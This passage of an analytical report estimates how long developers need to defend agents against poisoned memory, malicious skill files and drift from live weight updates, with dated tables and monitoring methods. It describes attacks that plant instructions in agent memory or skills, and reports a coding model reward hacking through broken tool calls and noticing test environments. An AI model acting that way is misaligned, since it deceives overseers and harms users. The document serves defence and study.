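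An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, would probably do even better. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AM-Sentry against one. Gao and colleagues fixed their 1,227 cases before the evaluation, and even the attacker in Zang and colleagues' tests knew nothing about the defences. All the success rates above are therefore better evidence about a basic control, which stops known or careless attacks, than about a defence that survives adaptation.

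### How long the defences take to prepare

No developer appears to have published how long it spent building a memory defence, so any figure for preparation time is an estimate. The dates of attacks and defences give a rough guide.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AgentPoison, an attack with direct access to the store |
| March 2025 | MINJA, an attack through ordinary questions |
| 2025 | Reports of incidents involving Gemini and Amazon Bedrock |
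| October 2025 | A-MemGuard, an early defence for agent memory |
| 2026 | Report of an incident involving Microsoft Azure |
| 2026 | Industry reference on integrity checks, snapshots and rollback |
| July 2026 | AM-Sentry, with checks at writing and retrieval |
| September 2026 | Zang and colleagues get past A-MemGuard more than half the time |

A-MemGuard came out seven months after MINJA. That is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to invent and test a defence when no suitable design exists, though it does not include the time needed to install the defence in a product. A-MemGuard also came out after 11 September 2025, when Anthropic first gave its Team customers memory in the Claude app. The time between a report about a company's product and the fix would best show how fast the company can respond, but the table gives only years, which are too coarse to measure that. The survey by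 Lin and colleagues also gives only a year for the industry reference, by Gudur and Rajkumar.

A developer starting now could adapt published designs. Torres and colleagues added AM-Sentry to five different agents by putting it in the software around them, without redesigning their memories. My estimate for a basic control is 30 to 90 days:

- 10 to 30 days to find everything that can write to memory, label the sources and restrict the shared stores.
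- 10 to 40 days to add checks at writing and retrieval, and a confirmation step for a few dangerous actions such as changing bank details.
- 10 to 20 days to test the result, including how many genuine memories it rejects.

The estimate is based on judgement, not measurement. A small company using Anthropic's memory stores might need less time because those stores already keep old versions and allow read-only access. A large company with many agents and older shared stores could need much more.

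A defence that survives adaptive attacks takes at least 600 days to prepare, and could take far longer. When Lin and colleagues expanded their survey on 19 November 2026, about 600 days after MINJA, none of the defences tested in these studies had survived adaptive attacks in general use. The designs with mathematical proofs protect narrower properties and depend on correct labels. By contrast, a rule that a person must confirm every new bank account takes days to write and doesn't depend on recognising the attack, although the attacker may still fool the person.

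### The margin for retrieval memory

The table shows the lead times for Anthropic's memory features minus these preparation times, in days. It uses the same 20-day confirmation delay as before.

| Warning | Lead time | Margin for a basic control | Margin for a defence that survives adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreaming, from first report to preview | 43 | −67 to −7 | −577 or worse |
| Dreaming, from code leak to preview | 36 | −74 to −14 | −584 or worse |
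| Claude app memory, from Team plans to all users | 172 | +62 to +122 | −448 or worse |

A team that waited for the first report of auto-dream would have finished even the quickest basic control too late. The positive margin in the last row applies only to people who got memory in March 2026. By then, the first Team customers had used it for months, and their warning time is unknown.

Research gave earlier notice. MINJA appeared in March, 164 to 194 days before Anthropic's Team customers got memory, depending on the exact day. It was a reason to start work, though not a sign that Anthropic was about to release anything. A team that started when it appeared, then spent 20 days assessing it and 90 days building a basic control, would have finished at least 54 days before the release.

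That team would also have had less to do when dreaming arrived. With source labels and checks already in place, it would mainly have needed to test whether they survived consolidation. If that took two weeks, the team would have had nine days to spare if it started at the first report of auto-dream, and two days if it started at the leak.

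## Skill files: audit trails and the time they take

A developer could probably build an audit trail for the skill files in its own product in one to two and a half months. Building one for a public registry, where strangers share skills, would probably take six months to a year, because it also depends on publishers and the makers of other agents. The first large attack on such a registry began 103 days after Anthropic released the skill format.

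### How an agent picks a skill

The skill format does little to show where a skill came from. Agent Skills' *Specification* lets authors add their name and a version number, but it has no field for a fingerprint of the files, a signature or an approver. Another optional field lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user first.

The agent chooses among skills by their descriptions, so a persuasive description gives a skill an advantage. *skills registry threat models* (2026), an analysis of skill marketplaces, cites tests in which four models chose a manipulated version of a skill over an equivalent original 77.6% of the time on average. Phrases such as "officially verified" make a skill more likely to be chosen, and any skill's author can add them. Most agents also keep every installed skill's description in the prompt, so a hostile description can affect an agent that never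 uses the skill.

A downloaded skill arrives from a publisher on a particular day, so there is an obvious time to inspect it. A skill the agent wrote may change one line at a time over several months, and it never passes through a registry's scanner. The main worry with a downloaded skill is malice. When an agent writes its own, the problem is more likely to be that it drew the wrong lesson from its work, although an attacker can influence that lesson too.

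Agents have a practical reason to write skills, since reusing them can save tokens. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the coding agent Codex wrote and kept tools for a set of spreadsheets. The first task used 15.7% more tokens than usual, but after five similar tasks the agent had saved about 110,000 tokens overall. The two reported figures for the first task's token use differ, so the exact saving is uncertain.

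### How skills go wrong

The most obvious failure is a skill that its publisher built to do harm. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator whose script gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A skill with harmless code can also be dangerous if its instructions tell the agent to send private files to a stranger.

A harmless skill can become harmful later. On many registries, "version 1" means whatever is in the author's online folder at download. Installed skills often update themselves, and may do so without asking the user again, even when the new version requests access to a password. If a registry frees deleted names after 90 days, a stranger can publish a skill under a name that other people's agents still look up.

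A skill's behavior can change without any change to its files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial advice skill called money-radar that downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time it ran. The skill included instructions to recommend these products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could edit the list to change the advice that every user received.

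Honest mistakes spread by the same paths, as an error in the design studio's tax program would spread to its four partner firms.

An agent can also save a bad habit and then build on it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, because the agent had already derived other skills from them. Removing all the derived skills as well recovered more of it, but not all. The researchers knew which skills to remove, but an ordinary developer would know only if they had kept a record of which skills came from which.

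### The attack on OpenClaw's registry

Users of the open-source agent OpenClaw can download skills from a registry called ClawHub. Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* dates the first malicious uploads to 27 January 2026, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the campaign's discovery to 1 February. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on the registry in about two days. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

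Most of the skills were presented as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. Two skills had a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of code that otherwise seemed to work. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

By 3 February, OpenClaw's creator had added a way for users to report skills. On 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would scan every skill on ClawHub. As OpenClaw describes the process, a language model examines the whole skill, including its instructions. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warned that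 the scans were "not a silver bullet".

That warning was accurate. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used nearly the same false installation instructions as the February campaign. Another contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Other researchers had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

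Larger scans of other registries found a much smaller share of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues examined two community registries in January, and *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, including ClawHub.

| Collection | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two community registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
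| ClawHub, by 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% |

The percentages depend heavily on whether an attacker was running a large campaign at the time. One attacker produced 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted each copy separately in its total of 76. These percentages don't measure a typical user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because some skills have far more users than others.

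### What scanners catch and miss

Liu and colleagues first searched the files for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions. These checks flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each one on an isolated system containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, fewer than 4% of the skills flagged. The automated process took about 72 hours on one server, so computing time is a small obstacle to scanning a registry.

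Some attacks probably went undetected because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed skills, they missed about 78 attacks, half the number they reported. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test, so the true number could be higher.

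Scanning only the code would miss most of the 632 flaws that Liu and colleagues recorded in the malicious skills, since 84.2% were in the instruction file and 8.5% in executable code. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector published in October, reads the instructions and sends those with high scores to a person, but it leaves attacks that exist only in the code to other tools. A registry needs to check both and compare the results, because a skill may install an ordinary program and then tell the agent to misuse it. Such a skill looks harmless if a scanner checks only the code or only the instructions.

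Auditing is harder when a malicious skill appears to have a harmless purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, of which 82 paired a hidden attack with a harmless purpose. One posed as a coding agent and sent all its traffic through a server named in its text.

Existing scanners also vary widely. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, Snyk Agent Scan was right about 93.2% of the skills it flagged, but caught only 28.7% of the malicious ones. Skill Security Scan caught 8.7%, and most of its warnings were wrong.

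Even the 93.2% would be lower on a real registry, where malicious skills are rare. By these figures, Snyk's scanner wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. At the same rates, it would catch about 45 of the 157 malicious skills in the January collection and raise about 2,000 false alarms. *MalSkills* did better in its own scan, with 400 of 620 warnings confirmed. Of those 400 skills, 262 were on three registries that claimed to have security checks.

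Scanners on a user's own computer also have to respect privacy. VirusTotal (2026) offers one for OpenClaw that by default checks instruction files only by hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. This avoids uploading private instructions, but the scanner can recognise only files VirusTotal already knows, so it can't recognise a skill the agent has just written.

### What the audit trail records

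An audit trail for skills needs enough detail to show where a fault came from and who has been exposed to it. The table shows an invented example of a record for version 4 of the design studio's invoice skill.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author or agent | The studio's assistant, working for the office manager |
| Source session | 3 June, invoice for an overseas client |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of every file in the folder |
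| Version difference | The tax program now charges no tax if the address has no domestic postcode |
| Permissions requested | Read timesheets and run the tax program |
| Test results | 12 of 12 saved invoices correct |
| Approver | The office manager |
| Signature | Made with the studio's key |
| Later uses | 212 invoices by 24 June |

The content hash identifies the exact files, because changing even one character produces a different hash. The skill *agent-supply-chain* (skills.sh, 2026) hashes every file in a folder and later recalculates the hashes to check for changes. Someone who can edit the folder may also be able to edit the saved list of hashes, so the developer should store the list elsewhere or sign it.

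A signature lets other people check who vouched for a skill's files and whether anyone has altered them. It doesn't make the skill safe, since a malicious publisher can sign one too. When an agent writes a skill, the approver's identity is more useful than the agent's, because the approver can explain what they checked.

The permissions field should record both what the skill requested and what the agent allowed, because some agents enforce a skill's list of permitted tools, others treat it as advice, and others ignore it.

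Each record of later use should include the skill's version, the session and any lasting change to the computer. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills that scheduled a task which kept running after the user removed the skills. After a single use, one skill in the *MalSkillBench* collection made every later session download and run the attacker's code, and deleting the skill would not undo that change.

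The experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests one more field, the earlier skills from which an agent derived the new one.

The developer can make the trail tamper-evident by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change, and a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere will still reveal it. The agent should not have permission to rewrite the trail, because a hostile skill can do whatever the agent can.

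### Tracing and withdrawing a faulty skill

On 24 June, a client of one of the partner firms asks why its invoice includes no tax. The firm looks up the invoice in the log and finds that version 4 of the skill produced it. Comparing that version with the previous one reveals the new postcode rule. The rule's source session, from 3 June, shows that the manager removed tax from one invoice because the client was overseas. The assistant noticed that the client had no domestic postcode and turned this into a rule.

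The 12 test invoices didn't reveal the fault because every domestic client in them had a postcode on file. The studio now searches the log for all uses of version 4 and finds 212 invoices, issued by the studio and three of the firms. Tax was wrongly left out of 19 of these invoices.

The studio adds the version's hash to a list of withdrawn skills. Each agent checks this list before loading a skill, so the agents at all four businesses stop using version 4 and return to version 3. The fourth partner firm had changed the logo in its copy, which gave the copy a different hash, so the list doesn't block it. The studio uses the record of where that copy came from to find it, along with three more faulty invoices. From the same record, the studio learns that one assistant had reused the tax rule in a skill for writing price quotes.

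The firms then correct the 22 invoices and the quotes. The studio adds a domestic client without a postcode to its tests, so that they catch the same fault if it returns in a later version. It also checks the assistants' memories for notes that contain the same rule.

Although the log worked throughout this example, 22 wrong invoices went out. The log helped the studio find and correct them, but only a check before a skill is used can prevent such errors. The agent's software has to refuse any skill whose hash is not on the approved list, and somebody has to examine each new version before adding its hash. A computer that loses its connection may not receive an update withdrawing a skill's approval, so the developer also has to decide how long it may keep using its last copy of the list.

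The publisher of money-radar changed the skill's advice without changing its files, so a hash check would not have stopped it. Unit 42 recommends watching for connections to sites that a skill's documentation doesn't mention. A stricter rule would block those connections until someone approves them.

### Testing a skill before the agent may keep it

A reviewer might have caught the postcode rule by reading the changes between versions, but many faults are harder to see. Another check is to compare the old and new versions on real tasks. Wei and colleagues calculate how many tasks this requires.

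Let *d* be the change in the average failure rate, which is negative if the new version does better. Let *m* be the number of fresh tasks in each comparison and *n* the total number of versions that the team will compare. To keep the chance of ever accepting a worse version to at most 5%, the team should accept a version only if:

d + √(2 ln(20n) / m) < 0

Suppose a new version fails 10 percentage points less often than the old one. If the team made only one comparison, it would need 600 tasks to accept the new version. If it planned to test one version a week for a year, it would need about 1,390 fresh tasks every week, because each comparison is another chance to mistake luck for improvement.

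A studio that sends 80 invoices a month can't do this, but a vendor with thousands of offices might, if its customers let it use their work. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent and come from the same mix as future work, which may not hold when clients or tax rules change.

A small office can save every past correction as a test and run the whole set before each update. This catches known mistakes that return, with little effort. It gives much weaker evidence about new mistakes, because the agent may have shaped the skill around those same cases. An average score can also hide worse results for a small group, such as a few overseas clients among many domestic ones.

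Small losses add up over repeated updates. If the studio accepts any monthly version that loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy on old tasks, accuracy could fall 12 points in a year without any version failing the test. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with last month's, would reveal the total loss.

### What ordinary software can lend

Developers of ordinary software have spent years on the same problems. Programs often depend on packages, code that other people publish on registries such as npm. At first, the file listing a program's packages might record only names and versions, so a registry or publisher could supply different code under the same name. *skills registry threat models* estimates that package managers took a decade to close this gap by recording hashes as well. Most skill registries still had the gap in June 2026.

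Skill developers can start with the results of that work. Skill files are ordinary files, so, as Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* points out, people can track them with Git, the program most software teams use to record changes. Git shows the differences between versions with almost no extra work and identifies each version by a hash.

Signing tools are also available. Sigstore lets publishers sign software without guarding a secret key for years. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes using it to sign the files that describe an agent to other systems. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* uses a related format in which one signature covers a whole skill folder.

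NVIDIA has combined most of these pieces for the skills it publishes. It scans each skill, signs it, and adds a "skill card" that names its owner, dependencies and known limits. It plans to add standard tests of how well the skills work. The example command in NVIDIA's announcement makes the checking program ignore unsigned files, so a user who copies it could miss a new script in the folder. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a strict check should fail if someone has added unsigned files.

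Skill registries would benefit from some of the rules package managers use, and adopting them would require no new technology. Package managers have begun to hold back new versions for 24 to 72 hours so that researchers can examine them before most users install them. They also separate withdrawing a version from banning its publisher. Several skill registries still hide all of a publisher's skills together, so when an attacker steals a publisher's password, the response also hurts users of the harmless skills.

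Withdrawing a skill is the hardest part to borrow. Many skill registries are little more than lists of links, and removing a link does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. After the February attack, Koi released a tool that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but users have to install it first.

Package tools also check code and do little to assess whether instructions are wise. An exact copy of the faulty invoice skill, signed by the right person, would pass all their checks.

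### How long preparation takes

Dated events show how quickly a registry can add one safeguard and how slowly others follow.

| Date | Event | Days after the format's release |
|---|---|---:|
| 16 October 2025 | Anthropic releases the skill format | 0 |
| 27 January 2026 | First malicious uploads in the ClawHub campaign | 103 |
| 1 February 2026 | Koi discovers the campaign | 108 |
| 7 February 2026 | OpenClaw announces scanning of all skills | 114 |
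| 1 June 2026 | ClawHub announces further screening with NVIDIA | 228 |
| 3 June 2026 | Signing still mostly absent from skill registries | 230 |

OpenClaw took six days from Koi's discovery to announce its scanning rule. That is fast, but VirusTotal had already built the scanner. The interval says little about how long a full audit trail would take, and no developer appears to have published that figure. A reasonable estimate for one developer's product is 30 to 75 days:

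- 5 to 15 days to find every place from which an agent can load a skill, then add hashes and version history.
- 10 to 25 days to record sessions, approvals and uses, and to make the agent refuse unapproved versions.
- 10 to 20 days to build tests for skills that the agent writes.
- 5 to 15 days to practise a withdrawal, including edited copies and computers that are offline.

The 75-day estimate is a judgement based on how much existing software the developer can reuse. A small team that already keeps its skills in Git might finish sooner, while a company whose staff have been copying skills between laptops for a year might spend all 75 days finding them.

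For a shared registry, 180 to 360 days is more realistic. The registry could probably add hashes, permanent version numbers and signatures in two to four months. It would then need thousands of publishers to sign their skills, and several companies to make their agents check signatures and stop using withdrawn skills. On 3 June, 116 days after OpenClaw's scanning announcement, most registries still had no signing. Some may not have been trying to add it, so this is only weak evidence of how long the work takes.

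### The margin for skill files

With the same 20-day confirmation delay as before, the margins differ sharply between one developer's product and a shared registry.

| Case | Lead time in days | Preparation in days | Margin in days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One product: first report of auto-dream to dreaming's preview | 43 | 30–75 | −52 to −7 |
| One product: open standard to Anthropic's smart reports | 266 | 30–75 | +171 to +216 |
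| Shared registry: format's release to first malicious uploads | 103 | 180–360 | −277 to −97 |

Dreaming is included here because its playbooks resemble skills. A team that waited for the first report of auto-dream would not have been able to trace or withdraw those playbooks in time. The smart reports, which suggest skills based on how a company's staff work, left far more time. But few observers in December 2025 would have predicted that product from the publication of a file format, so the margin is positive only for a team that acted on that vague sign.

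The registry's lead time ends at the first known attack in the campaign because the dates of the first registries are unclear. Users were already downloading skills before then, so the margin would be worse if measured to the first outside release. A registry that had added only a scanner could have been ready with 77 days to spare, allowing 20 days to confirm the sign and the six days OpenClaw needed. Its users would still have faced the attacks that scanners miss.

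## Weight updates: monitoring for drift and changed goals

On 26 March 2026, Cursor reported in a post that it was training its coding model, Composer, on live use and could release a new checkpoint every five hours. The post gave results from real users, so anyone who first learned of the practice there had no advance warning. Tests for drift already exist, and a developer could probably have them running on every checkpoint within about three months, but nobody appears to have a reliable test for changed goals.

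### How Cursor trains on live use

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a computer fairly well, but not the person giving the model instructions. Training on live use avoids this problem because the users are real.

The short cycle also helps training. A reward shows whether something the current model did was good. Once the weights change, the old rewards describe a previous model, and training on them is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has both a technical and a commercial reason to release each checkpoint quickly. Response times fell by 10.3%, alongside the small gains in lasting edits and user satisfaction.

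Before each release, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites. One of them is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several others, which test whether the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, leaves the code alone when a user only asked a question, writes good code and copes with interruptions. The report's main text doesn't mention any test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests or has changed its goals. Cursor may run such tests without describing them.

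### What Composer learned by accident

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training therefore makes broken calls more common on those tasks, even without any intent to cheat. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits had a similar cause.

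Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score, while real users complain when the work isn't done. This argument is good when users notice the fault, but much weaker when code has a hidden security flaw, since a user may accept it.

The problem has continued in later models. According to *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026), Cursor warned in May that Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking because of its training on artificial tasks. Cursor used agentic monitoring tools to find the problems.

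### Whether a narrow product warns of a general one

Cursor had already used live training on a narrower product, Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 12 September 2025) describes a system that handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next one.

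Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

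The Composer post came 195 days after the Tab post. Cursor reported its gains for Composer 1.5, which came out in February 2026, according to *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026). If live training of Composer began with that version, the Tab post gave 142 to 195 days of warning. If Cursor had already tried live training on the first Composer, released on 29 October 2025, there could have been as few as 47 days of warning.

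Tab was a good early sign of Composer because Cursor made both and Tab led to Composer. Cursor's *Composer*, which announced the first version, cites the company's experience with Tab as the motivation. But Composer is still a coding product, and by 26 November 2026, 440 days after the Tab post, no frontier developer appeared to have announced live weight updates for a general assistant.

One likely reason is that coding provides unusually clear feedback. A programmer keeps an edit or deletes it, often within an hour. If a general assistant gives someone advice about a job offer, the person may thank it right away but regret following the advice a year later. A developer could still train on the thanks, but that would reward advice more for pleasing the user than for being good.

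The method is no longer secret, as RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar loop for a coding agent, in which the model is updated using users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, which had announced plans to buy Cursor. That would give a company with a general assistant access to Cursor's experience, though neither company appears to have said that it would use live training there.

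### How an update changes more than the task

Weight updates could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request, most of them with a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, including when the request is harmful. Similarly, an invoicing assistant might learn to backdate invoices because most people who ask are correcting a typing error. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a live product.

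Ordinary training provides better evidence. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 on five groups of tasks and found that the average toxicity of their answers rose. The most toxic copy, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

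Side effects can also be harmless but so odd that a developer would be unlikely to have a test for them. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

The most worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code had this effect, while similar training without the insecure code did not. Live training could do the same if users kept accepting code with flaws they hadn't noticed. This is conjecture, because the experiments used deliberately bad data and live data would be mostly good.

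Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers. The first round of risky advice quickly produced misaligned answers. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have little effect.

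But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again, so the apparent cure had depended partly on a superficial difference in length. This result weakens claims that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse or well understood.

### Goals that change through reflection

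A model could also change its goals by thinking about them, although this is an argument, not a measured effect. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. The same habit could extend to higher goals, especially when two of them conflict or an unfamiliar situation makes the instructions unclear. Developers may even encourage this reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on those values and come to endorse them.

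A particular concern in the essay is value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose the studio's assistant is meant to be accurate, prompt and polite. It might conclude that all three are ways to keep clients happy, and then leave a correct but unwelcome charge off an invoice. If that conclusion entered shared weights, it would spread to every customer's assistant.

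The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree that reflecting on goals would lead to this. One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can train it to accept its instructions. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better training of a model's character will make large changes less likely. It also quotes Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can do open-ended continual learning at all.

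Cursor's method gives another reason for doubt, because it reinforces whatever came before a good reward. A private conclusion about values would enter the weights only if it happened to accompany work that users liked. That could happen, but the model doesn't choose what to train on, and reflection would be a greater concern in a system that did.

### Testing every checkpoint

The simplest monitor is a fixed set of requests that the developer gives to every new checkpoint before release. As with skill files, the developer compares the answers with those of a fixed older version, here the last fully tested one, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

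Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes many test runs. Suppose the tested version of the invoicing assistant complies with 1% of requests to help with fraud, and the vendor wants to notice if this rises to 2%. In 100 runs, the vendor would expect one harmful answer before the change and two after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how the test improves with more runs, assuming a new checkpoint every five hours.

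| Runs per checkpoint | Harmful answers that trigger an alarm | Time between false alarms | Chance of catching a rise to 2% |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100 | 4 or more | 11 days | 14% |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | 4 days | 85% |
| 2,400 | 42 or more | About a year | 83% |

With 1,000 runs per test, an unchanged model triggers the alarm just under 5% of the time. That might be acceptable for a yearly release, but at Cursor's update rate it means a false alarm every four days. With 2,400 runs per test, the vendor can set a stricter threshold and still catch most real increases at the first test, but it would need about 11,500 runs a day for this one behaviour.

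These numbers assume that the vendor already knows the 1% rate precisely. If it had to measure the rate for both versions, it would need about 1,800 runs of each to catch a rise to 2% four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The requests also need to vary, since asking the same question 2,400 times shows only how the model answers that question.

Rao and colleagues found a more basic problem with testing only harmful requests. Their misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of harmful requests barely detected the change. The vendor should therefore also ask ordinary questions, such as how to deal with a client who pays late, and check whether the advice has become dishonest.

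The tests must stay out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. Cursor tries to prevent this by running its evaluations on a copy of the software its customers use.

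### Measuring the distance from the tested version

A fixed pass mark can miss a change in the overall pattern of answers. Richter and colleagues designed a test that uses only the model's answers to check for any change in the distribution of scores for a behaviour.

The tested version and the current one answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets on the difference between the two scores, based on what it has learned from earlier prompts. It starts with a stake of 1. If *b* is the tested version's score, *b*′ is the current version's score and *f* is the network's betting rule, then after each prompt:

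new stake = old stake × (1 + f(b) − f(b′)) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the auditor will accept. If the true change is within the tolerance, the network's bets don't increase the stake on average, but if the change is larger, the network can learn to make bets that do. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening by luck. If the stake grew by 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

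The auditor can check the stake any number of times without increasing that 5% chance of a false alarm, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary test would increase it. But the 5% applies to each pair of versions, so a developer with a new version every five hours still needs a stricter threshold.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least changed checkpoints within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect bigger changes. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. In a separate trial, about 100 samples were nearly always enough to distinguish the translations of two quite different models.

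An outside auditor can use this method through the same interface as a customer, without seeing the weights. But the developer would have to identify which checkpoint gave each answer, because a day-long test could otherwise mix answers from five or six versions.

The test can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because the trigger may not occur in the sample. It also needs a program that can score the behaviour. Toxicity scorers exist, but Richter and colleagues note that measuring deception or deliberate underperformance is still an open problem.

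A measured change is not always a fault. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that the right behaviour can change as laws and customs do. For example, the vendor might want the assistant to follow a new tax rule. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each alarm reflects the intended change, a side effect or both.

### Looking inside the model

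Developers could also check whether the parts of the model that produce a safe behaviour are still there. They could record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as the tested version refuses some requests and answers others, and look for a pattern that separates the refusals from the answers. They could then give the same requests to each new checkpoint and see whether the pattern has weakened.

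The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks checking a model's internal features could take fewer resources than testing its behaviour and could give an earlier warning. If 50 internal features controlled refusal, a program could check all 50 after every update, and might find that some had weakened while the model still passed its behavioural tests. The Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected.

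But the Initiative also calls this a research gap. Current methods describe a model that doesn't change. If the old pattern disappears after an update, the model might have stopped refusing, or it might now refuse in a different way. The number 50 is only an illustration.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about internal warnings more generally, because their results show that an internal signal can work once and then fail. Earlier research had found that the direction of the weight changes turned suddenly as a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, and the signal did not consistently follow the model's behaviour across the whole experiment. They measured weights, not activations, so the result doesn't rule out the Initiative's idea.

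### Testing which goal wins

Most ordinary tasks can't reveal a changed goal. If the invoicing assistant is supposed to produce correct invoices but now aims for invoices that clients don't dispute, both goals usually lead to the same invoice. To detect the change, the developer needs cases in which the two goals lead to different invoices.

For example, Marlow owes a $400 late fee under its contract, and its emails show that it disputes every late fee. An assistant that aims for correctness includes the fee, while one that aims to avoid disputes leaves it out. The tester can vary the size of the fee and how angry the emails are to see how much pressure it takes to change the result. If the tested version always included the fee and the current version drops it whenever the client might object, the vendor has evidence of a change.

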